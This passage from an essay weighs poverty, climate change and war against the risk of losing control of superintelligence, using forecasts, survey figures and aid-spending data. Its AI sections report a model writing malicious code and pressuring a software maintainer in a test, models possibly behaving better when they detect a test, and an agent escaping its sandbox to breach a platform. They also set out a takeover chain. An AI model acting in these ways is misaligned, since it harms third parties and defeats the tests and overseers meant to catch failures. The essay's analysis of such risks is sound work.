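Poverty and war also overlap. Global Issues' *Nearly half the world's 1.1 billion poor live in conflict settings* (2024) puts the share of poor people living in such settings at 40%, or about 440 million, which is rather less than its title suggests. This figure again counts residents of countries exposed to conflict, who may not live near the fighting. Dawn reported from the same UN-backed study that poverty rates were three times higher in countries at war. The overlap is growing. According to Crónica Viva, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-affected places, or in both by 2030.

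This makes the total smaller, but it also means many people in it have several problems at once. A drought is worse for a family with no savings, and worse again if soldiers have closed the road to the market. It also means the three problems are not entirely separate causes. Anything that makes a family less poor also makes it less vulnerable to a flood, and the World Bank would remove the family from two of its counts.

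### From people counted to deaths and lost years

The World Bank's thresholds allow a rough estimate of how many people vulnerable to a disaster live through one each year. Hill and colleagues found that 57% of the world's population lives where the annual chance of a severe hazard is at least 1%, and 47% lives where it is at least 5%. If the 1.5 billion people at high risk are divided in the same way, a severe hazard hits more than 60 million of them in an average year. Most of those people survive, so the number of deaths is far lower.

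The sources on deaths are uneven. Prideaux's figure of 96,893 covers one kind of climate harm in one year. The Uppsala count covers people killed directly by violence, not those who died because a war had closed a hospital or ruined a harvest. There is no agreed number of deaths from poverty, but child mortality gives some idea. UN agencies estimated that 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, at about seven times the rate in rich countries. At the rich countries' rate, roughly 4 million of them would have lived.

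| Who is counted | Year | People | Measured harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC: residents of countries in the two most vulnerable of five tiers | 2022 | 3.3 to 3.6 billion | None |
| Benschop and colleagues: people exposed to a severe climate hazard and highly vulnerable | 2024 | 1.5 billion | More than 60 million people hit; 96,893 deaths worldwide from one kind of climate harm |
| World Bank: people living on less than $3.00 a day | 2026 | 811 million | Average consumption of $1.95 a day |
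| UNDP: people with a third or more of the weighted deprivations, in 108 countries | 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 4 million child deaths worldwide above the rich-country rate |
| United Nations: residents of "conflict-affected countries" | 2022 | 2 billion | None |
| ACLED: people within five kilometres of political violence | 2024 | About 1 billion | Nearly 160,000 direct deaths worldwide |
| UNHCR: people forced from their homes | 2024 | 123 million | Everyone counted has had to leave home |

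The deaths in the table come to a little over 4 million a year, nearly all of them among children. By the break-even formula, that is equivalent to about a 0.5% chance of human extinction over a decade. If each child would otherwise have lived another 65 years, counting lost years instead of deaths raises the equivalent chance to about 1%. These are low estimates of present suffering because they leave out adults who die of poverty, most deaths from climate change, the indirect deaths from war, and all suffering short of death.

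Including life in poverty requires judging how bad it is. If a person loses a tenth of a healthy year for each year in extreme poverty, 811 million people lose about 81 million healthy years annually. Adding the years lost to the deaths brings the total to about 350 million and raises the break-even probability to 1.3%.

That is well below the 3.8% that follows from 80,000 Hours' rough assumption of a billion healthy years a year. A billion is probably too high as a measure of health. After subtracting child deaths, it implies that each person in extreme poverty loses about nine-tenths of a healthy year annually, which would make their lives barely better than death. But the organisation's scale is coarse, and ending poverty would bring people more than health. Someone who thinks hunger, humiliation and lost schooling are worse than losing a tenth of a healthy year could reasonably choose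 a figure in between.

### Worst-case warming and human extinction

All these counts describe the present. The World Bank's count is based on today's climate, and the conflict count excludes wars that have not started. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties. Climate change and war have some chance of becoming far worse than these figures show, so it is misleading to treat AI as the only uncertain harm.

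Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, thinks climate scientists have paid too little attention to that chance. In a survey of IPCC authors by the journal *Nature*, more than 60% expected warming of at least 3°C by the end of the century. Yet less than a tenth of the mentions of temperature in IPCC reports refer to warming of 3°C or more, and the proportion has been shrinking. Kemp and colleagues had earlier proposed a research programme called *Climate Endgame* to study extreme long-term warming, mass deaths, the fragility of societies, and how climate change might combine with other catastrophes.

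Kemp puts the chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause 4.5°C of warming or more at 18%. That looks high, because the IPCC range he also quotes gives at least a two-thirds chance of between 2.5 and 4°C, which leaves at most a third for all higher and lower values. But even a one-in-twenty chance would be alarming. Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made the worst emissions scenario less likely, but points out that changes in the climate system could add to the warming. In one simple model, the breakup of a layer of low cloud causes about 8°C of further warming.

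Kemp is more concerned about crop failures leading to hunger, migration and war, with governments responding badly, than about heat alone killing everyone, which he does not expect. His example is Caracol, a Maya city-state that had two similar droughts. It came through one with few signs of trouble, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had already divided the city when the crisis began.

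A response to warming could be dangerous too. The cheapest way to cool the planet quickly would be to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming could occur within a few years, while people were still dealing with that disaster.

80,000 Hours doubts that climate change would end civilisation and worries more that warming could make other catastrophes, such as war, more likely. Kemp quotes two philosophers with similar opinions. Toby Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and William MacAskill finds it "hard to see" how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Kemp calls these assessments the least convincing he has seen.

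Part of Kemp's objection is about definitions. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, but what counts as potential depends on what people value. Kemp is right that this makes it hard to say whether a permanently poorer and hotter world would qualify. This vagueness matters much less for extinction, which would destroy humanity's potential on almost anyone's values. And if the definition is too vague to apply to climate change, it is also too vague to support Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI.

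Much of the remaining disagreement is about indirect effects. If a drought sets off a war between nuclear powers, Kemp would count the deaths as part of climate risk, while someone ranking problems separately might put them under nuclear war. MacAskill's doubt is about direct effects, so it does not answer Kemp's argument. But Kemp does not show that any chain of events would kill everyone. He says himself that academic papers calling warming an "existential threat" never explain how it would lead to mass deaths, and that nobody has done a comprehensive scientific assessment of whether ecological collapse could cause extinction. Mark Lynas, whose book *Our Final Warning* reviews the climate literature, thinks that 5 or 6°C of warming could end in extinction. David Wallace-Wells, the author of *The Uninhabitable Earth*, guesses that people would survive.

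There is therefore a much stronger case for taking catastrophic warming seriously than for expecting it to leave no survivors. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 meant the death of everyone now alive, that would be 8.2 million expected deaths over a century, or 82,000 a year, slightly less than Prideaux's figure for a single year. If Ord is ten times too optimistic, extinction would become the larger part of the climate problem, with 820,000 expected deaths a year. His estimate for AI would still be ten times higher, so an error of that size would change his ranking only if he has also overestimated the danger from AI.

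## How likely a loss of control over superintelligence is

The deaths and lost years of life from climate change, poverty and war over a decade are roughly equivalent to a 0.5% to 1.3% chance of human extinction. Some AI researchers estimate that the risk from superintelligence is far above that range, and some skilled forecasters estimate that it is below. People who want to deal with present suffering first often call the risk remote without estimating it.

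A risk may be called remote because it is far off in time, improbable, or dependent on a mechanism that nobody has observed from start to finish. These meanings call for different responses. The death of the sun is certain, but it is so far off that nobody needs to prepare for it. Pilots train for crashes even though a crash on any given flight is very unlikely. A drug that no human has taken may turn out to be harmless, but the lack of trials is a reason to be careful with it.

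### Far off in time

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence would arrive. To qualify, an AI had to outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

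In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050, which makes the overall chances about 20% and 40%. Superforecasters' answers were nearly the same. National-security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expect it sooner. Their median best guess was 2032, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

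Superintelligence would presumably come months or decades after general intelligence, depending on how much AI can speed up its own development. Even on the slower of these forecasts, a child born today will probably live to see general intelligence. Governments already plan for the sea levels of 2100, so distance in time is a poor reason to put climate change ahead of AI.

The forecasts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *“Why would you ruin your career?”*, 2026). Two months later, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

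Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. The mathematics results are hard to dismiss, though a sceptic may want to check which forecasts Todd chose, since he has spent years urging people to work on AI risk.

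These results are still in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cautions that they do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Running a hospital or a war may be harder to learn. It was reasonable ten years ago to describe superintelligence as "far off in time", but in late 2026 that is a minority forecast that needs an argument.

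### Low in probability

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about this risk, and the results later appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. One version of the question, which 1,321 researchers answered, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions, some with a deadline and some without. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

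Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking the question this way inflates the danger. AI Impacts got similar answers with four different wordings, which is some evidence against this, but all four mentioned extinction and could share the same bias. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Its article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. Both results can be right, because a researcher may worry mostly about other problems and still give extinction some chance when asked about it.

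Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at forecasting, as the AI Impacts survey researchers acknowledged. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether good forecasters would agree with specialists. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of prediction and argument, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading others (Hadshar). The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was about 3%. Specialists in existential risk in general gave a higher estimate of 4.75%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026).

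After months of argument, the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed by a factor of eight. Their later record does not settle who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Todd's scoring is a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure somewhat, because people who expect slow progress usually expect less danger from it this century, but a forecaster who was wrong about a mathematics test could still be right that humanity will survive.

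Experts' estimates of the risk depend strongly on how fast AI improves. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newest panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1% and 10%.

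If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who gave the fast world a 20% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. If she raised that 20% to 60% after seeing this year's results, her estimate of the risk would rise to 6.8%. A large mistake about speed would therefore not quite double her estimate, which is too small a change to explain most of the disagreement between forecasters.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Some panellists expected that such disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

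| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% on one version |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament: AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
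| IST: national-security practitioners, April to July 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% gave it at least a 5% chance |
| IST: same respondents | AI beyond human control with no way to regain it, within ten years | 33% expected it |

The last two rows concern the same people, a third of whom expected irreversible loss of control within ten years. This suggests that some of them do not equate losing control with mass death. No group in the table gave a typical answer as low as one in a million. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. Most people would call that unlikely, but few would accept it as the chance that a bridge collapses.

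### How "catastrophic" became "extinction"

The widely shared 10% figure, which Prideaux traced to a survey of 272 experts, does not belong in that table. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned these experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before.

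According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even with no deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so five similar years would pass the financial threshold if AI were responsible for the crimes. False information was one of the 18 risks, at 12.8%, and hardly anyone expects AI's factual errors to cause human extinction by 2030.

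Press coverage left out some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". In September, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) headed a chart of the survey's results with a question about how AI would kill everyone. The meme that Prideaux complained about presented the outcome as extinction.

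AI misalignment is the closest of the 24 risks to loss of control. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to prevent it. Forecasters in tournaments gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by the same year. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, 800 times the threshold in their own study, so most of the apparent disagreement may come from the different definitions.

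### Warnings from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. When he backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, Axios reported. Shendruk says Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2030, but "within the next decade" runs to 2036, so the mistake shortens the period from ten years to about four.

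Other insiders gave figures as high or higher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% without a timeframe, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Paul Christiano gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

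On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release to the public. Those models were far more powerful than the released ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down too, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

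These people are worth listening to because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. But many of them chose safety work because they were already worried, so their views are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Their percentages also don't come from a calculation that anyone else could repeat. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%.

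Shendruk calls all these figures hunches with a percent sign and thinks that averaging them only turns many baseless numbers into one. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control. If their criticism is right, it applies to the 0.38% estimate as much as to the 10% one, and it leaves the probability unknown rather than showing that it is zero. People also dispute whether such probabilities should guide decisions at all.

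In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport goes further and argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will work out the missing steps themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from AI companies' experiments.

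### An untested mechanism

The third meaning of "remote" fits best, because nobody has built a superintelligence or seen one escape. People who expect a catastrophe rely on a chain of reasoning, and the fullest popular version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds three points in it that the authors do not settle. With Newport's objection there are four, marked here as contested:

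1. Companies build a superintelligence (contested).
2. They train it instead of writing it line by line, so nobody can read its aims from the billions of numbers inside it.
3. Training it to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win.
4. Its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and leave no place for people (contested).
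5. Nobody notices and puts this right in time (contested).
6. It defeats human resistance, and kills everyone or takes control for good (contested).

Modest disagreements about these steps can produce much larger disagreements about the outcome. If each of the four contested steps has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the overall probability is 41%. At 50% each it is 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%, so the highest result is 256 times the lowest. This method is biased toward low estimates because splitting a story into more steps makes it look less likely. It also leaves out other ways humanity could lose control.

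The dispute over the first step, building superintelligence, is mostly about whether AI can take over AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies openly aim to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, and that no law of physics forbids it. Newport's claim that many of the necessary inventions are still missing may be true, but it was more reassuring before AI had made a major discovery.

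On the fourth step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured humans who survived and had children but left them with a craving for ice cream. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers to stop the process, look inside and set new tests. He also thinks AI systems might help solve alignment before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any system clever enough to do so would be too clever to trust. They add that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right, a claim Kraus finds rather bold.

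The fifth step depends on how people behave. The book describes a fictional AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Its makers hardly test it, hundreds of companies adopt it without question, and no government has meaningful rules. Real AI has now reached that mathematical milestone, but governments have been paying attention. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

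Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can learn only from systems too weak to kill them, and that those lessons may not hold for the first system strong enough to do so. They compare this to building a spacecraft for Mars and testing it only on Earth. Kraus doubts that the change from weak to strong systems will be so abrupt. If capabilities grow in small steps, each generation can help make the next one safe.

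The last step is whether a superintelligence would be powerful enough to take control. It might think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody has imagined. It would still need laboratories, materials and time, and it might face billions of other AI agents. Cheap models could monitor its messages for signs of scheming, and stricter biolabs could refuse its orders. Pessimists reply that the other agents might side with it. Nobody can test this step directly without risking a loss of control.

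### What today's systems have done

Researchers have begun to test some of the earlier links. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cyber-security test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access switched on and the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

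This is useful evidence on the fourth step. The model could often describe the harm and did it anyway, so understanding what people want may not be enough to make a capable model behave well. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". However, the testers had switched off the protections that a released model would have, and the model was pursuing a task that people had given it. Nothing in the account suggests that it was seeking power for itself.

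Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario and more often described it as a test. Anthropic may have made its models safer, or the models may behave better when a situation looks like a test. The attack rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The second would make the fifth step more likely, because tests would then miss the failures they are meant to find.

An OpenAI model also broke out of its test environment in July and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Newport considers this plain negligence. He says OpenAI removed the restrictions from an ordinary kind of AI agent and ran it in a poorly secured environment because the company wanted a good score on a hacking test. He may be right, but the argument for AI risk does not assume that companies are careful. If competition makes a firm reckless with a hacking agent, it may also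 make the firm reckless with a more capable system.

None of this comes close to showing that AI can kill everyone. According to Scribner, the *2026 International AI Safety Report* concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The incidents mainly cast doubt on whether AI will reliably follow its makers' intentions, while Todd's scoring suggests that the missing abilities may not be decades away. There is still almost no evidence either way about whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity.

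### Acting on estimates that differ a hundredfold

Comparing estimates on the same question narrows the gap but does not close it. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and Hubinger's figure is at least 200 times higher. Both estimates are for the death of everyone, so differing definitions cannot explain the remaining gap.

Being fairly sure that the sceptics are right is not enough to treat the risk as negligible, because a person who is unsure should average the two camps' estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk over the next decade is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her own estimate should then be 1.09%, more than ten times the sceptics' figure. To bring it below 0.5%, the bottom of the range for present harms, she would have to give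 the alarmed camp less than about a 4% chance of being right.

The same arithmetic can be abused, because anyone can announce a probability of 99.99%, and giving that person even a 1% chance of being right adds about one percentage point to the total. A confident claim with no supporting argument should therefore get almost no weight. Weights should be based on evidence such as a forecaster's record or how well someone answers objections to the contested steps.

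Many decisions are the same across most of the range of probabilities. Requiring companies to report incidents like the one in July, or to guard their models against theft, costs little and would be sensible even at 0.1%. A lasting ban on superintelligence would mean giving up whatever good it might do, and is much harder to justify at 0.1% than at 10%. People who disagree about the probability can adopt the first kind of measure while they argue about the second, although a long argument is risky if Hubinger is right about the coming decade.

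They can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. If newer models behaved just as well in tests they could not detect, people who are alarmed should lower their estimates. Newport and the superforecasters should raise theirs if AI began to improve AI with little human help and the improvements did not slow down.

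## What an extra dollar or worker achieves on each problem

An extra $1 billion a year would add about 0.05% to global spending on climate change, 0.6% to rich countries' development aid and 6% to their humanitarian aid. It would roughly double spending on keeping advanced AI under control. These differences matter because the next dollar usually achieves less where others have already funded the best opportunities, but they do not show which problem is worst.

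### Current spending

Global climate finance first passed $2 trillion in 2024, and the research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates $2.1 trillion for 2025. This includes commercial investment, such as in solar farms. Philanthropists gave only $6 billion to $10 billion a year to climate causes as of 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

Much less reaches the people most vulnerable to climate change. Rich countries raised $137 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2024. Only about $32 billion of this was public money for adapting to the effects of warming, according to Oxfam's opinion piece *Governments Falling 90 percent Short of Climate Adaptation Finance Needs* (Inter Press Service, 2026). The least developed countries received an average of $24.5 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate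 finance in 2024*.

Official development assistance is government aid to poorer countries, counting only the gift portion of loans. It fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, that is a drop of 23.1%, the largest on record. The OECD attributes three-quarters of the drop to the United States, which cut its aid by 57%. The 2025 total includes $23 billion that donors spent on refugees within their own borders. Humanitarian aid fell by 36% to $15.5 billion, and the OECD expects total aid to fall by another 5.8% in 2026. The preliminary figures do not list peacebuilding separately, but core funding for the UN system, which does some of that work, fell by 27%.

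80,000 Hours estimates that AI alignment and control receive about $1 billion a year and employ about 1,000 people. *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, written around 2023 by Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, put the price of a tenfold increase in AI safety funding at $1.5 billion, which implies that the field then had roughly $150 million a year. If the two estimates cover similar work, the budget has grown six- or sevenfold. If returns are also logarithmic, an extra dollar now achieves about a sixth of what it did then, so arguments for AI safety that rely on the old budgets make it seem more neglected than it is.

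A donor choosing between the best health charities and AI safety can no longer assume that AI safety is hundreds of times more neglected. GiveWell is an American non-profit that looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year, less than half of what AI safety receives. Governments also buy malaria nets and medicines, so total spending on that work is higher than GiveWell's grants. Spending on AI safety is still tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in making AI more powerful.

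| Spending | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance (Climate Policy Initiative) | 2025, estimated | $2.1 trillion | Public and private money worldwide |
| Adaptation finance for developing countries (Inter Press Service) | 2024 | $32 billion | Public money from rich countries |
| Development aid (OECD) | 2025 | $174.3 billion | Government grants and the gift portion of loans |
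| Humanitarian aid (OECD) | 2025 | $15.5 billion | Emergency relief, included in development aid |
| GiveWell's grants | February 2025 to January 2026 | $427 million | Mostly health programmes in poor countries |
| AI alignment and control (80,000 Hours) | Recent estimate | About $1 billion | Work to keep advanced AI safe and under control |

The aid cuts should make an extra dollar of health spending save more lives, because they leave cheap ways of saving lives unfunded. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) estimates that the fall in US spending could cause 500,000 to 1 million deaths. Its estimate based on the fall in new commitments is 670,000 to 1.6 million.

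Private donors are filling a small part of the gap. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its main funder would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. That is $1.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the fall in aid between 2024 and 2025. Reid says more funding "naturally lowers" what each additional dollar achieves, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can pay for.

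### How $3,000 saves a life in Nigeria

GiveWell (2024) explains its method using a grant to Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season. A monthly course costs only $1.37, but most of the children who receive it would have survived without it. The calculation has six steps:

1. $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses.
2. Each child needs four or five courses a season, so the money protects 498 children under five.
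3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year among them and the older children nearby, who also benefit because there is less malaria to catch.
4. About 70% of these deaths, or 2.9, would occur during the season when the medicine works.
5. The medicine prevents 46% of those, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Some other funders respond to the grant by spending their money elsewhere, which reduces the number of lives saved to 1.0.

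The first two steps rest mainly on the charity's records. The third rests on mortality statistics, and the fourth uses a seasonal share that GiveWell calls a rough estimate. The fifth rests on studies of children who took the medicine, and the sixth is a judgement about what other people would have done.

Even the better-measured steps may be wrong. The uncertainties named in GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) include drug resistance and an observational study that found smaller effects in large programmes than in randomised trials. If the medicine prevented 30% of deaths instead of 46%, saving a life would cost about $4,600. And if the same child were saved from death several years running, the calculation would count a new life each time. *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year* reports GiveWell's estimate that this exaggerates the benefits by only about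 10%, with a worst case of 80%.

The Nigerian grant was cheaper than most. GiveWell (2021), on a page updated in November 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life through its four top charities between 2022 and 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for malaria nets. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to these charities and estimates that the money will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. Donors have therefore already spent $1 billion at roughly this price, though it took them years.

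Spending another billion quickly would probably cost more per life saved. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that can save 200 lives with its first $1 million, by handing out nets where malaria is worst, but only 250 with the next $2 million. The average cost is about $6,700 per life saved, but donations after the first $1 million save one life per $8,000.

GiveWell's own grants show the same pattern. GiveWell compares every programme with giving cash to very poor people. In 2025 it generally considered funding programmes that did at least eight times as much good as cash, and it estimates that its average dollar did 16 times as much. By May 2026 it had lowered the minimum to six times. If an average grant saves a life for $5,000, a grant at the new minimum with the same mix of benefits would save one for about $13,000.

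Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. At $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion would save 200,000 to 333,000 people, equal to between a third and over half of that year's malaria deaths. The cost per life would be very unlikely to stay that low if donors spent the full $1 billion on malaria in one year, but spreading the money over several years and diseases would help. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), the charity could use another $4 billion to $5 billion over six years.

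Skilled staff may run short before money does. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) asks whether there will be enough concrete plans, and enough leaders ready to carry them out, to use the billions that donors may soon offer. If there are not, a manager who can set up a vaccination programme in a new region might achieve more by working there than by donating part of a salary. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving also cited the greater likelihood and earlier arrival of transformative AI as reasons to spend global health money faster. Worry about AI can therefore increase spending on present suffering, at least by a funder that has already divided its budget between the two.

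### Giving cash to very poor people

Saving lives is only part of reducing poverty. Moorhouse and colleagues describe more than 300 studies of cash transfers, which let poor families decide for themselves what to buy. A review of 15 years of research found that the transfers reduced poverty and child labour and increased school attendance. Recipients rarely spent the money on alcohol, tobacco or gambling. More children in school does not always mean more learning, because some schools are very bad.

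Dennis Egger and colleagues tested whether handing out cash raises local prices and leaves neighbours who receive nothing worse off. In their trial of more than 10,000 households in Kenya, these neighbours consumed more too, without significant inflation. Other studies of effects on neighbours have had mixed results.

Partly because of such effects, well-studied programmes can still surprise researchers. In September 2026 GiveWell said new research had led it to rate the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, three to four times as highly as before. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and says nobody should take them literally. They also depend on moral judgements, such as how much extra income is as valuable as preventing a death. If estimates can change this much for a programme that researchers can test on thousands of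 families, estimates for AI safety could be wrong by far more.

Moorhouse and colleagues estimate that ending extreme poverty for one year would cost $258 billion. They began with a Brookings estimate that $100 billion would be enough if each poor person received exactly the right amount. They then assumed that a third of recipients would not be extremely poor, that everyone would receive 50% more than the minimum, and that overheads would add 15%. These adjustments bring the total to $259 billion, so their figure can't also include the inflation adjustment they mention. They used the World Bank's old poverty line of $2.15 a day, when just over 600 million people were below it. The cost would be higher at the present line of $3.00, which 811 million people are below.

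Even $258 billion is about one and a half times all development aid in 2025, and many families would need help again the next year. But some would use the money to buy livestock or start a business and stay out of poverty. At this price, an extra $1 billion would keep more than 2 million people out of extreme poverty for a year. More trials cannot settle whether that is better than saving 200,000 lives, because that is a moral question.

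### Climate adaptation and preventing wars
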